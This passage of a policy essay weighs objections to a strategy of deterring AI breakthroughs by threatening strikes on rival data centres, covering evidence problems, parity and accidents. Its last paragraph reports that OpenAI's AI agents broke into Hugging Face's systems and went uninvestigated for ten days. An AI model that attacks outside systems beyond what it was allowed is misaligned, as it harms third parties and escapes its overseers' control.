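Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a breakthrough in AI research may look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but this scheme requires a state to strike first on uncertain evidence. The damage might not last, since a developer can keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start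 the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

The objections about evidence become more serious near parity. A country that is clearly behind at least knows which project to watch. When two countries are level, either could pull ahead with a method the other has not seen, and each may mistake routine progress for the start of a breakout. A state also gains more from delaying its rival by a few months when that delay determines who leads.

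Accidents could add to the danger. If an American developer's AI agents attacked a Chinese company as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the attack for deliberate sabotage before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI did not begin to investigate until ten days after its agents' first break-in. A working incident channel would be most useful during such a delay, if the developer knew enough to use it and the other government believed the message.
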